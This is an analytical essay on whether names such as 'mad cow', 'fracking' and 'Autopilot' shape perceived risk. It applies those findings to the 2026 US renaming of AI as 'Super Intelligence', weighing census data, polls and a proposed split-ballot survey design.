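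More dramatic names for climate change don't seem to have made people more willing to act. In *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* (2024), Danielle Goldwert and colleagues compared ten terms, including "climate crisis" and "climate emergency", among more than 6,000 people in 63 countries. However, the study relied on what people said they would do.

### "Mad cow disease"

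Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE) is a fatal brain disease of cattle, better known as mad cow disease. In 1996 scientists concluded that people might catch a form of it. *Risk Perception of the "Mad Cow Disease" in France* (Setbon, Raude and colleagues, 2005) describes the long period of fear that followed, when French people avoided beef and the market collapsed as never before.

Sinaceur, Heath and Cole (2005), in *Emotional and Deliberative Reactions to a Public Crisis*, compared the names French newspapers used for mad cow disease with how much beef people ate. Consumption fell in the months after many articles had used the label "Mad Cow", but not after articles had used the disease's scientific names. Government action on the disease followed the use of scientific names rather than "Mad Cow".

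This is the only one of the four cases in which researchers linked a name to the behaviour of a whole population. But nobody assigned the names to the articles at random. A reporter might write "mad cow" in a story about a dying teenager and "BSE" in one about testing procedures, and the first story would put more people off beef whichever name it used. The officials' behaviour could be explained similarly, since technical articles may have reported findings that required a response or covered measures that officials were already preparing.

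A laboratory study by the same team makes it more likely that the name itself mattered. Participants based their choices only on their emotional reactions when they read about "Mad Cow", but also considered how likely they thought harm was when they read a scientific name. This fits the affect heuristic well and suggests that a vivid name can change how people reach a decision even if it doesn't change their estimate of the danger. A survey that measured only how likely people thought the disease was to hurt them could miss this effect.

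"Mad cow" also sounds slightly comic, but the French public was evidently still frightened of the disease. This complicates the prediction that a silly name would make AI seem less dangerous. However, the French had already heard that the disease might kill people, and people would not learn anything similar from a phrase like "super duper AI". The emotional name was also two to four times as common as the scientific names, according to Sinaceur and colleagues.

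### "Fracking"

Hydraulic fracturing, which most people call "fracking", extracts gas or oil by pumping water, sand and chemicals into deep rock at high pressure. In *Public opinion on energy development*, Clarke, Hart and colleagues (2015) ran a national split-ballot survey of 1,000 Americans, asking some about "fracking" and others about "shale oil or gas development". Those asked about "shale oil or gas development" were more supportive, saw more benefit relative to the risk, and had more positive first thoughts about it.

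The researchers did not find that the effect depended on people's political ideology, although it did for global warming. The pattern resembles the affect heuristic. But the milder phrase also mentions the products, oil and gas, and calls the activity "development". Some people may have liked it better because it reminded them what the drilling is for.

#### A name against a description

For *Public perceptions of shale gas in the UK*, McNally, Howley and Cotton (2018) asked 100 residents of York, a city close to proposed drilling sites, about "fracking" and another 100 about "using hydraulic pressure to extract natural gas from the ground". Support was 28% for "fracking" and 51% for the longer description. With groups this small, the true difference could be anywhere from about 10 to 36 points.

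People who read "fracking" were also more likely to think the process carried some risk (86% against 68%), and they rated the risks as more severe. On a five-point scale of support, the gap between the wordings was 0.43 points after the researchers adjusted for people's background and values. It fell to 0.16 once they accounted for how severe people thought the risks were. They conclude that perceived risk explains most of the difference in support. The link between risk and support is positive in the paper's table but negative in its text, and it must be negative for this explanation to work.

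The residents' answers suggest where the extra fear came from. Those asked about the disadvantages of fracking most often mentioned contaminated water. One told the interviewer to see *Gasland*, a 2010 documentary with scenes of tap water catching fire. Others mentioned earthquakes, which had made the news after test drilling near Blackpool in 2011. People who read the description seldom mentioned contaminated water and more often complained that gas distracts from renewable energy.

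So "fracking" reminded people of things they had already heard. Those who read about "hydraulic pressure" may not have realised that it was the process from the film. If so, the description didn't calm them about fracking, because they weren't thinking about fracking.

#### Adding the name to the same description

Kromer, Goidel and Climek (2017), in *Does It Really Make a Fracking Difference?*, dealt with this problem better. In telephone surveys in Louisiana and Maryland, they described the process to everyone, including the chemicals, but told only half of the respondents that it was "hydraulic fracturing or fracking". They then asked whether it was safe and whether the state should encourage it. The table shows the share who said the state should:

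| Survey | With the name | Without the name |
|---|---|---|
| Louisiana, 2012 | 39.0% | 52.0% |
| Louisiana, 2013 | 38.4% | 51.6% |
| Maryland, 2013 | 25.0% | 29.2% |

The name cut support by 13 points in both Louisiana surveys, while the smaller difference in Maryland was not significant. Much of the lost support in Louisiana became "don't know" answers, which rose from 13% to 26% in 2012 and from 13% to 22% in 2013. The effect was strongest among committed Republicans, who were otherwise the most inclined to support drilling.

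Kromer and colleagues found no significant effect on perceived safety, which is hard to reconcile with McNally's explanation. Their data don't rule out a modest effect, since 34.5% of people in Louisiana in 2012 thought the process safe when they heard its name and 42.5% when they didn't. The policy question is also flawed because its two versions differed in more than the name. The version without the name asked about "drilling for natural gas by this process", while the other did not mention natural gas. In a state whose economy depends on energy, omitting those words could also reduce support.

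None of these surveys measured behaviour. The fracking industry prospered under its unattractive name. *American Views on Fracking* (Clarke, 2016) reports that fracking produced about half of America's oil and natural gas in 2015, up from less than 5% a decade earlier. New York State, however, banned it. Prices and geology probably contributed more to the growth than the name did, and nobody has shown whether the name helped bring about the ban.

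### "Autopilot" and its rivals

Many new cars can steer and control their speed at the same time, but the driver must supervise throughout. Engineers call this Level 2 automation, and carmakers sell it under various names. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) describes a 2018 national telephone survey in which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, tested five of these names on 2,005 drivers. Each driver heard two of the names, chosen at random, without the carmaker's name or any other information, and said which activities would be safe while using each system.

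IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that drivers were more likely to consider each listed activity safe with a system called "Autopilot", Tesla's name, than with a system called by any of the other names. Forty-eight per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. About 800 drivers answered for each name, so a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Six per cent thought they could safely take a nap with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems.

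Nissan's "ProPilot Assist" had the next-highest score on the hands-off question, at 33%, according to Car Throttle's *Using Names Like 'Autopilot' For Assistance Systems Is Misleading, Survey Suggests*. Its name also contains the word "pilot", but "Assist" may have reminded people that the driver still has a role. Cadillac's "Super Cruise" scored no higher, although it was the only one of the five that did not warn drivers for taking their hands off the wheel, and instead used a camera to check that they were watching the road. Drivers were therefore not guessing correctly what each product allowed.

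The result fits the idea that people infer a machine's ability from its name. Familiarity may have contributed, since many drivers presumably knew that Autopilot was Tesla's and had heard the company's claims about it. Each person also judged two names, which may have encouraged them to look for a difference. Still, the name that suggested a more capable machine lowered the risk people perceived.

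#### Did the name change how people drove?

The survey doesn't settle this, because it measured what drivers considered safe, and few of them had driven a car with such a system. IIHS describes three fatal Tesla crashes between 2016 and 2019 and says drivers were misusing Autopilot in this way. In the 2019 crash, in Florida, the car had not detected the driver's hands on the steering wheel. These cases show that some owners relied too much on the system, but not that another name would have changed their behavior.

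Regulators acted without waiting for proof of that. In October 2016, Germany's transport regulator called the term "Autopilot" misleading and asked Tesla to remove it from its advertisements (DW, *Germany to Tesla*, 2016). A German competition body took Tesla to court and won a ruling, according to Automotive Fleet, but *Tesla Reportedly Wins Autopilot & FSD Marketing Lawsuit In Germany* (Loveday, 2022) reported that Tesla eventually won the case.

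In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted a judge's finding that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law, and gave Tesla 60 days to act. Tesla stopped using the word in its Californian marketing and so avoided a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars, according to the department's statement in SCVNews, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension After Administrative Case*. Tesla had already renamed its more advanced system from "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

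In February 2026 Tesla sued to reverse the decision. It argued that nobody could buy or use either system without seeing repeated statements that the car was not autonomous (Los Angeles Times, *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators*, 2026). It also argued that the department had failed to show that the terms misled consumers (Tech Times, *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Autopilot, Full Self-Driving Marketing Restrictions*, 2026).

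The IIHS survey shows that the name alone gives drivers the wrong idea, but owners also receive manuals and warnings, so the survey is only a partial answer to Tesla. In a better test, researchers would give new owners the same car and instructions, vary the name of the system, and record how often the owners took their hands off the wheel.

Tesla's latest change comes close to a case in which only the name changed. In October 2026 Germany's transport ministry called "Full Self-Driving" misleading, and the company renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe. It kept the old name in the United States, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, found that the new German sales page was a translation of the American one with the name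 replaced. The page still claimed that the system is seven times safer than human drivers.

Comparing Germans with Americans would prove little, because the roads, laws and software differ. Researchers could learn more from Dutch drivers, since their regulator approved the system in April and some of them may have used it under both names. However, Tesla also agreed with Germany on a tighter limit on speeding. If Tesla changes the software at about the same time as the name, researchers won't be able to separate the effects of the two changes.

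### How far the comparison with AI holds

These cases resemble AI in different ways:

| Case | Do the names refer to the same thing? | Is the subject partisan? | Do people have direct experience of it? | Does one name claim greater power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | Nearly | Strongly, in the United States | Of weather, but not of a century's trend | No |
| Mad cow disease | Yes | Not obviously | Of beef, but rarely of the disease | No |
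| Fracking | Yes, but people may not realise it | Yes, though less consistently | Rarely | No |
| Driver assistance | No, but the products are similar | Not obviously | Rarely, in 2018 | Yes |
| AI and superintelligence | Often not | Less clearly than climate | Of chatbots, but not of superintelligence | Yes |

The mismatch in the second column limits what we can learn about advanced AI from the first three cases. BSE is the same disease whatever it is called, but "superintelligence" usually means a different machine from a chatbot. The comparison works better when a company or government renames existing products.

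#### Party differences

The climate studies suggest that researchers should report the effects of AI's names separately by party, because Villar and Krosnick's overall average hid two opposite reactions. But Republicans and Democrats may not disagree about "superintelligence" as they did about "global warming". Sceptics could cite snow as evidence against "global warming", and the name implied a human cause that many of them rejected. Neither problem applies to "superintelligence", and nobody disputes that humans create AI.

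Conservatives and liberals reacted differently to warnings of AI catastrophe in Engagious' July focus groups, but both supported specific safety measures. A name could also become partisan because of who uses it, as might happen with "Super Intelligence" now that the federal government has adopted it. The climate experiment didn't test this because its questions didn't attribute either name to a party.

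#### Experience and stored associations

Few people in these studies had seen a drilling site or used a Level 2 system, so they had little to judge by except the name and what they had heard. Their reactions are therefore a better guide to how people would respond to names for advanced AI than to new names for a familiar chatbot.

People can also react to a name because of what they have heard, as the residents of York did. "AGI" and "superintelligence" have some associations from films and the news, but a newly invented name has only its tone and literal meaning. It would gain associations if reporters used it when covering serious incidents. After a disaster, a company might therefore make a system seem safer by renaming it, but probably only until the public connected the two names.

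#### A name that claims more power

"Autopilot" is the closest parallel to calling today's AI "superintelligent", because both names overstate what a product can do. The IIHS results support the prediction that users of a "superintelligent" assistant would check its answers less carefully. They don't imply that people would worry less about AI catastrophe.

A name that suggests great ability can lower or raise perceived risk, depending on what people think might go wrong. A driver-assistance system is dangerous when it is less capable than its user believes, so such a name makes it seem safer. A machine that might escape human control is dangerous because of its ability, so the name should make it seem more dangerous. The same person could trust a "superintelligence" with her tax return and still fear what its successors will do.

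#### What people can do about the danger

The beef study gives little guidance on how a frightening name for AI would affect behaviour. A shopper afraid of mad cow disease could protect her family by buying chicken, but someone afraid of superintelligence can't protect herself by giving up chatbots, because other people could still build it. She would have to vote, donate or write a letter, and the climate results offer no evidence that a more alarming name makes people more willing to do such things.

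Regulators also can't easily treat "superintelligence" as they treated "Autopilot". The California DMV could check Tesla's words against the fact that its cars could not drive themselves without supervision. To stop a company from calling its chatbot "superintelligent", a consumer agency would first need a definition that the company could not plausibly claim to meet. The agency might have a good case under the strict definition, which requires a machine to outdo humans at practically everything. But if the company said it only meant that the chatbot beats most people at certain tasks, the name would be much harder to prove false.

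## The US government's change from "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

In September 2026 the US government began calling ordinary AI systems "Super Intelligence". The change came with an official order, a legal definition and a stated reason, which few renamings of AI have had. That should make its effects easier to study, but pollsters do not appear to have collected the data needed to tell whether the new name changed anyone's view of the risks.

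### From an online vote to an executive order

At an AI summit in Washington in July 2025, President Donald Trump said that he did not like anything artificial and that the name should change. Late that year he suggested "supreme intelligence" but left the decision to the industry's leaders, according to Gândul's *Trump vrea să schimbe termenul de „inteligență artificială”*.

On 19 September 2026 Trump polled Truth Social users on a new name for AI. Yeni Şafak's *Trump opens poll proposing new name for artificial intelligence* lists the options as "Superior Intelligence", "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence". NDTV Profit's *‘Very Ineloquent’* reports that almost 30,000 people voted within about an hour, with "Superior" leading at 42%. The next day Trump dropped "Supreme", which he said was losing badly because of its "relationship to the Supreme Court" (Hindustan Times, *‘Superior’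 or ‘Extreme Intelligence’?*). The old name was not an option, and the votes measured which new name his followers liked, not whether any of the names made AI seem safer.

Trump announced the change from "AI" to "Super Intelligence" on 22 September in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly, where he said that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. In an online vote around that time, "super" beat "superior".

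According to Știrile ProTV's *Trump a anunțat că SUA va redenumi oficial inteligența artificială*, Trump also said in the speech that the people warning about AI were the same ones who had warned about global warming, and that "global warming" had become "climate change" because the planet was cooling. The planet has been warming, but his remark shows that he saw names as a way to win arguments about danger, at least when his opponents chose them.

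On the day of the speech, the State Department bureau in charge of missions to the UN received an e-mail telling it to use "SI" in all its documents and remarks (Lee, 2026, *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’*).

On 29 September, Trump signed an executive order extending the change across federal agencies. The White House published the order that evening in *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), and Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints the text. The order requires agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows, and not to acknowledge the old terms. Agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants, and the order does not bind companies or the public.

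The order gives Super Intelligence the same definition that federal law already gives artificial intelligence. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people, so a program that predicts which e-mails are spam could qualify. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition that better reflected the technology's capabilities.

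The same day, technology executives signed a separate document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls and on internal and external reviews, according to NOWnews' *川普高調替AI改名「超級智慧」*. Trump called it morally binding.

### The case for the new name

In the order, Trump argued that today's systems far exceed what scientists imagined when they named the field, and that the government's vocabulary should reflect this. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes a similar argument from a White House fact sheet, that "artificial intelligence" implies the technology only imitates or automates human thought, when it also helps people do things that were previously impossible.

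Neither of these explanations mentions fear of AI, but Hindustan Times describes the change as an attempt to improve public opinion of AI amid anger about electricity prices and job losses. Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, also thinks the White House is worried that a backlash could slow economic growth and let China take the lead. eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026), an article by the news agency AFP, reports his comments. They are probably right about the motive, since Trump said the new name "sounds much better", but his remark doesn't prove it.

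The official argument has some merit. A name from a 1955 research proposal may not suit the technology of 2026, and "artificial" does sometimes mean "fake", as in an artificial smile. People who take it that way might underestimate both the benefits and the risks of AI. Trump told the UN that the technology was amazing and that "we have to be careful". Campaigners who accuse companies of playing down how powerful their models are could agree with that.

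A strange name can also become ordinary. eNCA points out that "artificial intelligence" never satisfied all scientists either, but they came to accept it. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1969 that it might be easier to "cleanse the phrase than to dispense with it". His remark also supports keeping the old name, because by 2026 most people who said "AI" had presumably stopped thinking about the word "artificial".

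There is little evidence that "artificial" makes the technology seem fake. In Langer and colleagues' survey of ten terms for decision-making software, "artificial intelligence" had the third-highest score for competence. Trump's justification for "super" also doesn't fit the definition, because he described the most advanced systems but applied the word to all the others as well.

### What experts expected

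Dubé thought it was wishful thinking to expect a name that mischaracterises the technology to reverse public opinion. If "artificial" already frightens people, he said, "super" seems "far more worrisome". Ronald Kline, a historian at Cornell University, said "Super Intelligence" suggests going beyond human intelligence rather than simulating it, which might make the name more worrying.

Harry Enten, CNN's chief data analyst, also thought the name could make things worse for Trump. The Daily Beast's *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Reality After Trump Tantrum* reports his view that Americans are afraid of AI surpassing human intelligence, and cites a September CNN/SSRS poll in which 88% said they were worried about AI becoming smarter than humans. Specialists use "superintelligence" to mean roughly that kind of AI, but people have to make the connection themselves. Someone who fears AI smarter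 than humans may hear "Super Intelligence", think of a chatbot that gave them the wrong train times, and conclude that the government is exaggerating.

Simon Coghlan, who teaches digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, said the name "Super Intelligence" exaggerates what AI can currently do and is unlikely to stick, according to The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos said developers have a strong incentive to use such names, but called this "just marketing". Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, objected that the government was renaming AI and asking its developers to police themselves instead of dealing with the risks.

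The experiments on other names give Dubé and Kline some support. People infer what a machine can do from its name, so "super" may well make AI seem more capable. But the name "Autopilot" made drivers feel safer, so a grander name for AI could increase trust in chatbots as well as fear of their successors. Neither Dubé nor Enten distinguished between these reactions.

Repeated use might also make the name less frightening if people mainly see it in routine settings. On the day of the order, Trump launched America.gov, a website where people can ask an AI system about government services. The White House used the new term to describe it. The administration planned to add passport renewals and Medicare enrolment.

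### Who uses the new name

On 8 October, Trump wrote in a post, quoted in TechRadar's *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA*, that the White House considered anyone who used the term "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY!", but he did not say what would happen to them. On a holiday weekend that autumn, he complained that the Fox News presenter Shannon Bream kept saying "artificial" on her programme, and said the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the new term mandatory.

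Federal agencies mostly complied. The Navy ordered all its commands to use "Super Intelligence" in documents from official letters to war game plans. A month earlier, Attack of the Fanboy's *Why is the State Department replacing artificial intelligence with super intelligence?* had reported a similar order for diplomats.

*A 'super' rebrand* (Simkins, 2026) describes the memo, which gave senior commanders 30 days to check their public releases, internal websites and presentations and report back. The Justice Department gained a Super Intelligence Task Force, but the government's main website on the subject kept the address ai.gov.

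On earnings calls about a month after the order, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX said "super intelligence", while the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet said "AI", according to Tom's Guide. Zuckerberg had been promoting "personal superintelligence" since 2025, so the change was a small one for him. An industry lobbyist told AFP that he expected companies to use the new name with the administration because this "isn't a fight you need to pick".

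Even Republican politicians have been slow to adopt Trump's new term. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* cites a *Washington Post* analysis in which only about one in 12 of their online posts about AI used it. During Federal Reserve panel discussions, speakers said "AI" 141 times and "SI" or "super intelligence" 25 times, about 15% of the total.

Google search data are mixed. TechRadar found that American interest in "super intelligence" roughly tripled at one point after the order and then settled down, while worldwide interest showed no such rise. Enten found that over a month, people in all 50 states searched for "artificial intelligence" more often than "super intelligence". Neither result is strong evidence of how people speak day to day, since many who searched for the new name probably wanted to read about Trump's order, and people who say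 "AI" seldom type out "artificial intelligence".

The new name's limited uptake matters for any study of its effects. If most Americans still hear "AI" from their employers, their phones and the news, the new name is unlikely to have caused a change in public opinion that autumn.

### The Census Bureau's question

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found that from 19 October the bureau asked instead about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The bureau gave the executive order as the reason. IBTimes UK reports the answers before and after the change:

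| Did the business use it? | "AI", 5–18 October | "Super Intelligence", 19 October–1 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 24.6% | 24.2% | −0.4 points |
| No | 65.8% | 61.9% | −3.9 points |
| Do not know | 9.6% | 13.9% | +4.3 points |

The rise in "do not know" is too large to be chance. The bureau sends each survey to about 200,000 businesses. Even if only 10,000 had replied each time, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.9 points for a simple random sample.

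The new name could well be responsible. Unfamiliar terms can put people off answering. In one Louisiana survey, naming fracking in a description of the process roughly doubled the share of "don't know" answers. But the examples in the question also changed. Those in the wording the bureau announced in December 2025 were technologies, such as machine learning and voice recognition, while the new ones are uses, such as data analysis, forecasting and pricing. A manager who would once have answered "no" may now remember the company's forecasting software and wonder whether it counts, which would produce the same pattern under either name.

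The two surveys also went to different businesses, because each business answers only once every 12 weeks. The bureau could check whether this affected the results by comparing the October group's answers with the same group's answers from late July and early August, when the question still used "AI". Better still, it could have sent the old name to half of the businesses and the new name to the other half, with the same examples. With 200,000 businesses in each round, even a small difference would have been detectable.

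These results measure businesses' use of AI rather than public fear of it, but they suggest how the new name could distort a poll on risk. If it makes more people answer "don't know", the share who say they are worried may fall even though people are no less worried.

### The polls of autumn 2026

General polls from the period show a public that was already uneasy:

| Poll | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
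| Economist/YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65% said AI was advancing too quickly |
| Politico | September | 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity |
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September | 25% approved of Trump's handling of AI and 58% disapproved |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | 64% said AI was developing too fast |

The first result comes from YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* and the last from Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Attack of the Fanboy reports the Politico figure. In the Quinnipiac poll, which had a margin of error of 3.8 points, 71% of respondents said they would be more likely to support a candidate who wanted stricter safeguards on AI. Quinnipiac began polling two days after Trump announced the new name at the UN and finished two days before he signed the order.

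The first and last rows can't show whether the renaming made a difference. They show that 65% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast in early June and 64% in early October, but the figures come from different pollsters, and AP-NORC published its poll only nine days after the order. Both pollsters also reported their results as opinions about "AI". A poll that never mentions "Super Intelligence" can detect an effect of the name only on people who heard it elsewhere and whose views of "AI" changed as a result.

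Pollsters have a good reason to keep the term "AI". In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) described "Artificial Intelligence or AI" to respondents as technology that lets computers do tasks humans typically do, and it used the same introduction for its comparison with April 2025. If pollsters changed the name, it would be harder to tell whether a shift in answers came from a change in opinion or from the new wording.

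If a pollster switched to "Super Intelligence" and found that worry had risen by four points since the summer, the new name might have caused the whole increase. Or it might have lowered worry by one point while news of AI systems breaking into other companies' computers raised it by five. A single before-and-after comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations. Other events could also have affected the result. Dario Amodei had called for slower development, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had proposed their ban on superintelligence, and candidates were campaigning for the November midterm elections.

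Approval of Trump's performance as president was also falling before he renamed AI, from 38% in June to 32% in July in Quinnipiac University (2026)'s regular polls of registered voters. People who lose confidence in a president may also lose confidence in the technology he promotes. Enten pointed to an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which 30% approved of Trump on AI, but this doesn't show that the name is unpopular either, since respondents may have been thinking of data centres or jobs.

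### Separating the name from Trump

A split-ballot poll would avoid most of these problems, because everyone would answer in the same week, after the same news. No pollster appears to have published one that compares "AI" with "Super Intelligence". The poll would need an extra step to separate reactions to the word "super" from reactions to Trump, because Americans may associate the new name with him.

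Everybody in such a poll would read the same short description of programs that write text, make images and answer questions. Half would read that these programs are called "AI", and half that they are called "Super Intelligence". Some people in each half would also read that President Trump has encouraged American companies to develop the technology. That sentence is true under either name, whereas a pollster could not honestly tell the "AI" group that Trump prefers the name "AI".

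The share who say they are worried might then look like this (the figures are invented):

| Group | "AI" | "Super Intelligence" | Effect of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans, Trump not mentioned | 50% | 53% | +3 points |
| Republicans, Trump mentioned | 47% | 44% | −3 points |
| Democrats, Trump not mentioned | 65% | 68% | +3 points |
| Democrats, Trump mentioned | 68% | 77% | +9 points |

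In this example, the name alone worries both parties slightly more. Mentioning Trump changes its effect by

−3 − 3 = −6 points among Republicans

9 − 3 = +6 points among Democrats

If the two parties were equally large and the pollster combined their supporters' answers, these changes would cancel out. The name would appear to raise worry by three points whether or not the question mentioned Trump, hiding the partisan reaction much as the overall average did for "global warming" and "climate change". Detecting a six-point change of this kind within one party would require polling about 8,700 of its supporters, by the same arithmetic as for two names.

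Even if the question doesn't mention Trump, many respondents will think of him because they know that "Super Intelligence" is his name for AI. A pollster should ask respondents whether they have heard of the renaming in a separate survey a few weeks earlier, because asking just before the main questions would remind them of it. The pollster could then compare people who had heard of it with people who hadn't. The two groups would differ in other ways, including how closely they follow politics, so this comparison would be less reliable than the randomised ones. Repeating the poll in Britain or Australia might also help, because fewer people there are likely to have strong feelings about what Trump calls the technology.

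The pollster should also test the Census Bureau's compromise, "Super Intelligence, formerly AI". People can see from it what the new name refers to, but they can also see that the name was changed, and may wonder why.

### One name for two kinds of machine

The older meaning of "superintelligence" is AI that exceeds human intelligence, which is how Merriam-Webster defines it, according to Attack of the Fanboy. The government now uses nearly the same word for existing software, including software much less capable than a person. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* warns that this could cause confusion, and notes that the bill from Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence in the older sense. An American could therefore hear that one branch of government uses SI to answer Medicare questions while members of another want to ban it.

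Consider a pollster who asks whether the government should ban superintelligence. Say that 60% of people support a ban when they think the question is about machines beyond human ability, but only 15% when they think it is about AI in general. If everyone has the first meaning in mind, support is 60%. If a fifth of respondents have picked up the government's meaning, it falls to

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 15% = 51%

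Support would appear to have dropped nine points even though nobody's opinion of either technology had changed. The error could go the other way in a poll about present systems. Someone asked how much "Super Intelligence" worries her may think of a future machine that escapes human control, and report much more worry than she would about her chatbot.

A definition in the question would reduce the problem. Careful readers of a written survey might also notice the difference between "Super Intelligence" and "superintelligence", but the two sound the same over the telephone.

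The meaning of "Super Intelligence" may also change. The order called for a definition that reflects the capabilities of the most advanced systems, and Congress could adopt one that excludes simpler software. If the Census Bureau then kept asking businesses about "Super Intelligence" in the same words, some would have to change their answers even though their software was the same.
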